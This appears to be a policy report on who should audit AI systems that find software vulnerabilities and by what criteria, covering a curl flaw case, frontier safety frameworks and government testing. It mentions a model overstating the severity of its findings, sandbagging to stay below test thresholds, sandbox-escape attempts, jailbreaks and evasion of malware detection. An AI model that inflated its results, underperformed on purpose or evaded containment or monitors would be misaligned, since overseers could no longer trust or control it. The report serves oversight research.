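# Auditing AI systems that find software vulnerabilities: who should do it, and by what criteria

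## What AI vulnerability-discovery systems do and what an audit of them could examine

An AI vulnerability-discovery system is an AI model, together with the tools around it, used to find flaws in software and often to show that an attacker could exploit them. Current systems are built on large language models, which can read source code, point to possible flaws and, with suitable tools, write and run small tests to check for them. Parts of this search were automated long ago by static analysers, which scan code for known bad patterns, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. During 2025 and 2026, language models began to find flaws that those older tools had missed for years. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of this ability, Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave it to selected organisations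 under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Who should check these systems, and by what criteria, is still unsettled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, convened experts from government, industry and universities on AI and cybersecurity. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists several problems, including the lack of any widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Part of the difficulty is that people who call for an "audit" often mean different things, and the differences are easiest to see in the history of a single flaw.

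### One flaw, from scan to installation

curl is a free program and code library that moves data between computers. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, in more than twenty billion installations by its maintainers' count, and its 176,000 lines of code have had years of attention from human reviewers, fuzzers and static analysers. In spring 2026 the Linux Foundation, through a project called Alpha-Omega, offered curl's lead developer access to Mythos. The access never arrived. Someone who already had it ran the scan instead, and the curl project received the results on 6 May.

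A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. The one in this case concerns encryption. Several older protocols for mail, file transfer and directory look-ups open an unencrypted connection and then switch to encryption with a command called STARTTLS. curl saves time by reusing open connections, but should first check that the new transfer requires the same encryption settings as the old one. For these protocols the code skipped that check, according to curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), the project's security advisory (the number comes from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). A transfer with strict settings could therefore use a connection that an earlier transfer had opened with lax ones. Every version from 7.30.0 to 8.20.0 had the flaw.

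The model in the curl scan worked within a harness, the set of tools, workflow, data and limits that people place around a model so that it can do a task. This harness was fairly light. A person steered the session, several instances of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked each candidate against the source code before recording it. The search also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants of old mistakes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a heavier harness, which the browser maker's engineers built on top of their existing fuzzing machinery. They had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, on plain code reading but gave up because of the false alarms. That changed once the harness could write and run test cases. A suspected flaw is confirmed if a test page makes the browser fail in the predicted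 way, and discarded if nobody can reproduce the failure. One test case, a very small web page, added more than 65,535 rows to a table and overflowed a counter, exposing a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years.

Validation follows discovery, and in curl's case it eliminated four of the five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in the scan report. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them. Three of the rejected findings described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug with no bearing on security. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few false alarms, so the model had analysed the code well but overstated the significance of some findings. The pattern recurred in the autumn with a later Anthropic scanning service, for which *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) counts five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs among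 45 findings.

An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. None was needed to identify the curl flaw, and curl's advisory contains none. *CVE-2026-8286*, a page on the flaw from Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, suggests that an attacker would interfere with the traffic between the two computers and pose as the trusted server. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take much more work. Mozilla's engineers point out that a single serious bug in Firefox is usually not enough to take over the browser, because the code that displays a web page runs in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers, and the attacker needs further flaws to get out of it. Mozilla generally rates a bug as serious from the way the program crashes and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, rather than building an exploit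 to check. Counts of vulnerabilities therefore measure something different from counts of working attacks, though public discussion often treats them as the same.

The curl project handled the report by coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of flawed software privately and publishing after a repair or an agreed delay. A curl developer, Stefan Eissing, wrote the patch. On 17 June the project alerted a private mailing list of operating-system distributors, who ship curl inside their own products, and on 24 June it released the repaired version and the advisory together, 49 days after the report. The credit line names Andrew Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos". (The same flaw would now take another route. Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to file reports of low and medium severity in public, and keeps only the graver ones private.)

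A repair helps only the machines that receive it, and Ubuntu and Debian distributed this one differently. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, issued its security notice on 30 June, according to GCVE's *usn-8487-1* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) lists repaired packages for eight releases, though only subscribers can get those for the four oldest. Debian, the volunteer-run system on which Ubuntu is based, had repaired its development versions by 4 August, but on that day Debian's *CVE-2026-8286* still listed three earlier releases as vulnerable because the maintainers considered the issue minor.

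They had reason to, since curl itself rates the severity as low. Yet the flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which counts as high, and Red Hat rates it "Important". Ubuntu displays the high score but gives the repair low priority, citing curl's judgement. Red Hat and the public catalogue agree on 8.1 partly by coincidence, because Red Hat assumes that the attacker needs no account and the victim has to do something, while the catalogue assumes that the attacker has some privileges and the victim need do nothing. These four competent organisations disagreed about how much one small, fully documented flaw mattered, so an auditor who wanted to grade a model by the severity of its findings would first have to choose whose ratings to use.

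### Why one capability serves attack and defence

Defenders and attackers do the same work until someone reports the flaw to the maintainers. Both want a list of suspect places in the code and a test that separates real flaws from false alarms. A report detailed enough for an engineer to fix a flaw also gives a good start to anyone who wants to exploit it, so Mozilla normally keeps its detailed reports closed for several months after the fix ships, while slower users update.

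An advisory from FreeBSD (2026), an operating system used mainly on servers, provides a more serious example than curl's. The flaw allows remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine over a network. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Carlini's finding went to the project, which published corrections on 26 March 2026, but a criminal with the same model and the same result could have kept it secret. Attackers already use the same loop of proposing, testing and refining as Mozilla's harness. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone had several AI agents try malicious code against different security products until it escaped detection.

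Defenders and attackers need different things once a flaw is found. A defender has permission to change the code and can remove a whole class of flaws at once. Mozilla's engineers, for example, had already changed Firefox to block one known route out of the sandbox, and according to the harness logs, the model later tried that route many times and failed. An attacker has to assemble a complete exploit chain, but needs only one that works against one target that has not yet updated. A test of how well a model finds flaws therefore cannot determine whether releasing it will do more harm than good. That depends on who gets the model, how quickly fixes reach users, and what barriers separate the running system from other people's networks.

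### Four objects of audit

The path of the curl flaw passes through four separate matters that an auditor could examine.

| Object | The auditor's question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which flaws can the system find, and can it turn them into working exploits, when a skilled tester tries to get the most out of it? | Repeated runs on unfamiliar code and in cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks); a record of the harness, budget and number of attempts; human checks of the claimed findings |
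| Safeguards and access | Who can use the capability, and what stops everyone else? | Attempts to get past refusals and filters; the rules for admitting users and the list of those admitted; monitoring records and closed accounts |
| Containment | Can the system, in testing or in use, reach networks that it has no permission to touch? | Network settings and logs of outgoing traffic; the passwords and keys within the system's reach; deliberate escape tests; proof that someone can stop a run, and how quickly |
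| Handling of flaws | What happens to each flaw between discovery and repair? | Dated records of validation, report, reply, patch and publication; a list of who could see unrepaired flaws; the size and age of the backlog |

Capability looks the most straightforward of the four, but the curl scan shows how little a single run establishes. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred corrections in curl within eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone before Mythos scanned it. Its finding of one low-severity vulnerability therefore applies only to that code, in that month, with that harness. Results also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance. A low score after weak elicitation may be reassuring, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. The system being tested also changes quickly, so an audit of one month's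 combination of model and harness would not cover the next month's. Mozilla's engineers call it trivial to swap a new model into their pipeline, and they report that each upgrade improved how well it found bugs, built test cases and explained the results.

Safeguards need a separate audit because two products can have the same underlying capability but different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Anthropic says both use the same underlying model. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, a less capable model answers it, while Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. A capability test on the underlying model would give the same result for both products, even though they pose quite different risks to the public. The audit should also cover who gets access and whether the access restrictions work in practice.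 Bloomberg News reported in April that several unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

How much containment matters depends on what the system does. In the curl scan, the model read files. Mozilla's harness runs code in many short-lived virtual machines at once, and engineers let the model alter parts of Firefox while it looks for a way out of the sandbox. A system that practises complete attacks on a simulated network must have the tools to attack a real one. In each case, a written instruction to stay within bounds is weak evidence that the system will do so, and an auditor would want to see what the network physically allows.

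Much of the evidence about how flaws are handled lies outside the developer's control, which is an advantage. Anyone can check the dates in curl's advisory against those in Ubuntu's and Debian's trackers, and an auditor could follow a sample of findings in the same way. Outsiders cannot see the flaws that a developer has found but not yet reported. The criteria would also have to define where the developer's responsibility ends. It would be odd to mark Anthropic down because Debian's users had to wait, since Anthropic did not decide that. It is harder to judge a developer that sends maintainers more reports than they can read.

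### Evaluation, audit, certification and regulation

An evaluation measures what a model can or will do, and its result can be a number with no judgement of whether that number is acceptable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based examination, typically of whether something complies with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines fixed beforehand. An audit differs from an evaluation in having these criteria and in reaching a conclusion that other people can rely on. For example, running a model on a hundred programs and counting the flaws it finds is an evaluation, while checking whether a developer reported every flaw within the period it had promised is an audit. In certification, a recognised body formally states that a product, firm or person has met a standard, and the certificate is usually valid for a limited time. Through regulation,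 the state makes requirements binding and attaches penalties, and it may use audits and certificates to check compliance.

Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system. A second party has an interest in using the system, such as a bank that tests a model before running it on the bank's own code. A third party is independent of both. An intelligence agency that tests a model and also wants it for its own operations is therefore a second party, even if it has no ties to the developer. A firm that the developer selects and pays is harder to classify, because it is formally a third party but has a reason to please its client.

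Most testing of AI models began as first-party testing. The standard complaint, which appears in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Security testing of ordinary software offers a partial model for improvement. Rumman Chowdhury, as summarised by Stanford HAI, sees a lesson in the legal protection that outside security testers have won, but warns that AI is harder to examine than software because it behaves probabilistically and it is difficult to say exactly how a harm comes about. Her warning applies most to capability and safeguards. Containment and the handling of flaws are easier to audit because they leave settings, logs and dated letters, which auditors in other fields have long known how to read.

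### What the existing standards cover

Several families of standards touch on the subject, and each takes in a different piece of it.

The best-known AI standards concern management. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary risk framework that tells organisations how to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and companies can obtain a certificate for meeting them. The maker of a vulnerability-discovery model could hold that certificate, which would attest to its policies, assigned responsibilities and working process for assessing risk, but not to what the model can break into. Guidance on managing risk can also lack detail. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which analyses how well AI standards protect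 AI systems themselves, attributes the remaining gaps partly to insufficient instructions for implementing NIST's framework.

ISO/IEC has published general guidelines for testing AI-based systems, which cover quality questions such as how to test software whose correct output nobody can specify in advance. NIST's January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models is more relevant and includes an appendix on cyber misuse. The draft contains voluntary advice for developers on measuring and reducing the risk, but no pass mark that an auditor could apply.

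Vulnerability disclosure has mature standards. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a software maker should receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and fix reported vulnerabilities. The curl project broadly followed this pattern in May and June 2026. But both standards are written for the maker of the flawed software, and both predate models that can produce reports faster than a volunteer team can read them. They help with only the last of the four objects of audit, and mostly with the part of it that the AI developer does not control.

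The newest work comes from penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. CREST, an industry body that accredits such firms, added two sets of requirements on 28 July 2026. One covers a firm's governance and oversight of its own use of AI, and the other is an optional annex on AI-enabled penetration testing (CREST, 2026). Ten companies were the first to gain accreditation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. A month later CREST launched a separate standard for firms that test other people's AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, describes it as an answer to buyers who had no recognised way of judging a tester's expertise. These schemes come closer to addressing AI that finds flaws than any of the older standards do. In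 both, however, CREST accredits the service provider, so a firm can pass with a model whose full capability and safeguards nobody outside the developer has examined.

None of these documents gives an auditor criteria for all four objects, and for capability and containment they offer almost nothing that an auditor could apply to a system that discovers flaws. Such a standard may exist somewhere, since standards bodies have a good deal of AI work in progress and some of it may cover these systems, but GAO's finding makes it unlikely that a widely accepted one is in use. One of GAO's sixteen policy options is to restrict autonomous AI in consequential security functions until it is certified, which would require the kind of criteria that its experts reported missing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes standing boards that would write and revise the rules for AI audits,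 as in other safety-critical industries, instead of a fixed standard. The audits would cover the whole development process as well as the finished product. A board that can revise its criteria is attractive for systems that change with every new model, but someone would still have to carry out the audits.

### Five answers to the question of who should audit

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, draws on nine auditing regimes from other industries to consider whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves, support private auditors or do both. The disagreement over who should audit vulnerability-discovery systems is wider, with five competing positions.

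- Developers should assess their own systems, because they know them best and can test them before anyone else has access.
- National security agencies should do the testing, because they hold secret knowledge of attacks and targets, a view with some footing in US Executive Order 14409, which singles out models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.
- Public testing institutes and regulators should do it, because they answer to the public and have neither a product to sell nor offensive operations to run.
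- Independent private auditors should do it under agreed standards, because developers lack the distance and governments often lack the staff.
- Nobody should audit the models as such, because similar capability will spread to systems that no auditor ever sees, and the law should instead hold software makers and users responsible for flaws, repairs and misuse.

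## The case for developers assessing their own systems

Developers already do most of the assessing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks share a basic design in which a company names the severe risks it wants to avoid, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. The company's own staff run most of the tests, and its executives decide what the results mean.

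### What a developer can do before anyone else

The best argument for developers assessing their own systems is that they can do so during development. A model can become dangerous before it is finished, because engineers give it tools and test it on attacks while training continues. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company checks its models at various checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule. Once a model in development reaches the top capability threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that limit the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An auditor who receives only the finished model cannot help limit these earlier risks.

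OpenAI had to act on this rule in August 2026, when its new model, Astra, performed so well in a few days of internal tests that the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the top level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company reached that conclusion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and put automatic monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can call in a security team to interrupt a run. An outside body could have moved that fast only if it already had people inside the company, with access to the model and the authority to stop work.

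Developers can also change a test as soon as it stops being useful. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, according to the changelog of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company's most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. A standards body that revises its criteria once a year would find it even harder to keep its tests current.

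Outside testing also risks spreading the capability. To find out what a model can do, outside testers need it with its safeguards off, and every organisation with that access is another place from which it can leak. In its August post, OpenAI promises to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work, which suggests that it sees their premises as a possible source of leaks.

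All this makes a strong case for the developer testing first, but it is less clear that the developer's tests are the best ones. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that outsiders may work much harder at drawing out a model's abilities than the company works at assessing the danger. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. The same exception would be hard to justify for breaking into computers, because criminal groups and intelligence agencies do that professionally.

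Some evidence of weak elicitation also comes from a developer. In a review of its policy's first year, published in October 2024 and reproduced in Anthropic (2026), Anthropic reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps. The episode is two years old and did not specifically concern cyber capability, but it shows that full access to a model does not guarantee a thorough test.

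### Where the companies set their cyber thresholds

OpenAI's two relevant levels are High and Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could reach High. One reason was a jump in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI does not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

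A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. The definition sensibly describes real attacks rather than test scores, since a model's score on practice exercises is weak evidence of how it would perform against a bank's defences. But the definition has no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so two competent auditors could examine the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached Critical.

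In Astra's case, OpenAI settled the question itself. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, it said that the model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began the release two days later. OpenAI can therefore release a model at the Critical level, but it must add safeguards, and it judges whether they are enough.

Google defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One category covers help with preparing or carrying out a cyber attack. Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer examination and a response plan. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

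Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds cover different grades of chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers the automation of research. Anthropic deals with cyber attacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic says it uses that framework to grade models in tiers for several risks, including cyber offence.

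| Framework | Cyber threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Critical | As for High | The same, plus safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | A critical capability level, with an alert threshold below it | Google, with advice from internal and external experts as needed | A response plan; external release once Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
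| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | None; a separate compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A public Risk Report every three to six months on the policy's own list of threats |

All three companies consult outsiders but make the decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for feedback from academics, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate", and Google's wording is similar.

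Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automating AI research, so a model could be the best in the world at breaking into networks without triggering a review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can still ask for one. The policy's changelog shows no cyber threshold added or removed since the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have withheld Mythos Preview in April on its own judgement, perhaps guided by the tiers in the compliance framework, and not because its main safety policy required it to.

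### Who gets the unrestricted model

A developer that concludes a model is too dangerous for general release must then decide who may use it. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with more than forty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. It was meant to let them find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June it had grown to about 200 organisations, with partners in more than fifteen countries and in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

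Anthropic has published little about how it chooses partners. The tracking page for its policy includes a plan from October 2024 to give some partners adjusted safeguards, based on the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding and wrote it mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear risks in mind. The criteria are reasonable, but they have no scale, so a rejected applicant could not learn from them what to change. A related service, OSS Scanner, does have published eligibility criteria, which it borrows from an older scheme that Google helped to create. Anthropic has used OSS Scanner to scan open-source projects since October 2026. The service carries less risk, however, because the projects receive reports and not the model.

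The selection has consequences well beyond the company. curl's lead developer, for example, never received the promised access. Several European banks had no access either, and the French company Mistral AI began to build a model for them. The same spring, Anthropic refused a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. American officials believed Beijing was behind the request, but the Chinese embassy denied this. A government might have made the same choice, but it would have had to answer for it to a parliament or a court. The US government has since begun to set its own criteria for trusted partners.

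The controls on access to Mythos Preview failed on the first day, when unauthorised users from a private channel on Discord, a chat service, got in. According to Bloomberg News, they used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Even careful vetting of Anthropic's partners would not have stopped people who were not partners and who got in through information lost by another firm. An auditor of access would have to look at suppliers, login credentials and monitoring as well as the list of approved names. It is less clear how much harm followed. The developer can also cut off someone who is using the model on its computers, which it could not do if they had stolen a copy.

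OpenAI also gives some users more access than others. It first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This lets the company learn from a small group before it admits a larger one, but it also makes the admission rules one of the main safeguards, so an audit that skipped them would miss much of the risk.

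In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the restricted and public versions of one underlying model. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the company sorts cyber-related requests to Fable into those it allows, monitors or blocks. These filters are meant to give the public a useful model while limiting the hacking ability to vetted defenders. If they fail, anyone with a subscription may have something close to Mythos.

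Much therefore depends on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Some unlock minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating them because companies and governments had no agreed way to discuss how serious a given jailbreak was. It had a recent reason to want one. On 12 June the US government had barred all foreign nationals from using either model, on grounds of national security, and Anthropic had withdrawn both from every customer until the government relented at the end of the month. The scale is a start, but it will be used to grade the filters of the company that wrote it, so an auditor would want to know who else had agreed to it.

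### Internal auditors who report to the board

A company can assess its own systems and still keep the assessors separate from the people who build them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could adopt an arrangement that is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. A chief audit executive draws up an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

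The auditors could work at three levels, covering the model, the surrounding systems and governance. They would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters hold up under attack. In the surrounding systems, they would examine access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. In governance, they would look at who can approve a release and who can overrule a safety decision. These levels include capability, safeguards, access and containment. The handling of newly found flaws is not among the paper's main examples, but an auditor could add it with little effort because it leaves dated records.

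Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date fastest as new jailbreaks and versions appear. Audits of governance cost less and stay current longer, but they give little evidence of what the model can do. This trade-off is awkward for systems that find vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, so an annual audit of the model would have covered only one of the three versions. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, from yearly reviews to continuous checks, which would suit this case better.

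The paper also compares in-house teams with outside firms and finds a mixture most promising, with an internal chief audit executive bringing in outside specialists as needed. The most sensitive material could then stay with a few employees while outsiders see enough to challenge the conclusions. The paper bases its argument on professional audit standards and practice in other industries, not on a trial at an AI company, so how well the arrangement would work there is an open question. It cites earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who was among the first to propose internal audit for AI developers and worried about keeping auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

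The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Anthropic already does some of this. Its staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously, it regularly reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. But because the outside review covers only procedure, Anthropic could pass it by filing every required report on time, even if the reports underestimated what the model could do.

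### Commercial interest

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the company deciding whether a model is safe also wants to sell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives this as a reason for publishing goals that outsiders can measure the company against.

The developers can reply that they have acted against their own commercial interest. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the open market, and the public could not buy a model of the same class for two months. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, under a framework it had written itself. Anthropic also has some internal checks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and the company does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop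 employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

These costs and protections are real, but a restricted launch can also be good business. Anthropic's launch brought it enormous publicity and put its model into some of the world's largest companies, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was caution. A harder test of that caution would be a dangerous, profitable model that a rival's is about to overtake. In most cases, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by others.

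### Thresholds that the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow those recommendations alone. It keeps a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own.

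The other two companies have similar exceptions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. But the same update allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. Google may take into account that similar models are already available with few protections when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. For all three companies, the standard depends partly on how the least careful competitor behaves. An auditor could therefore check whether a company had followed its framework and still learn little about whether the public was safer.

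Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make things worse, because companies with weaker protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing but a weaker one for letting each company judge when the condition applies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. On this view, people had read the policy as more binding than it was, which may be fair to Anthropic but confirms the objection.

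A better reply is that the changes are public. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of differences, and the board must approve each change after consulting the Trust. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic welcomed the law partly because it stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. But publishing the changes does not set a minimum standard, and Anthropic says the law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

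The 2024 review includes a small example of this. Anthropic had promised evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. The reasoning is good and the disclosure was honest, but Anthropic both recorded the missed deadline and decided that the deadline was wrong. An outside auditor would have recorded the missed deadline and left that decision to others.

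### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Much of what developers report about cyber capability rests on evidence that only they hold. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its first fifty Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Only about a tenth of these had been disclosed by September, according to security researcher Patrick Garrity, so outsiders could not examine most of them. Researchers also dispute some of the claims about what Mythos can exploit. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, makes a similar complaint about Google. It welcomes several of the April changes to the framework but criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

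Developers have a good reason for some of their secrecy, since a full account of an unrepaired flaw or a successful jailbreak would help attackers. Anthropic's policy lets more people see the full information without publishing it. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report unredacted. Any outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They see everything the law allows and may publish their criticism, including of how the company treated them. These are better terms than many auditors in other industries get. But the policy entitles reviewers to the report and some answers to their questions, and doesn't mention access to the model, so they can test the report's reasoning but have to trust its measurements.

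Anthropic does not see self-assessment as a permanent arrangement either. In its policy, it describes outside review as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it, and concludes that the best long-term solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legal obligations for companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors.

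## The case for testing by national security agencies

A developer can measure how well its model breaks into a practice network, but it knows much less about who would misuse the model and what they would attack. National security agencies gather that kind of information, which is the main reason to let them test the most capable models before anyone else outside the developer gets access. In the United States, the leading candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from foreign communications and computers and protects the government's classified systems. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which AI models have enough cyber capability to need special handling.

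### What these agencies can bring to a test

The value of a cyber test depends on how closely its targets resemble real ones. An intelligence agency may know which power-grid equipment a foreign service has been studying, or which exploits criminals are trading, and can build its tests around them. It can also tell whether an attack is new or one that foreign services have used for years. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for American intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, so his argument supports giving the agencies access but not necessarily the final decision.

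Testing also produces material that would be dangerous if it leaked, such as working exploits for unpatched flaws. The agencies have closed networks to store it and staff with security clearances to handle it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory government testing, argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government testing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported in November.

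But the agencies have not always kept such material safe. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that, under the new order, concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

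Secrecy can also protect the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts another reason for classifying the benchmark: adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect.

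### Executive Order 14409 step by step

In May, before the order was signed, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about which of them should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump had also called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Section 3 of the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines a classified test with a voluntary review.

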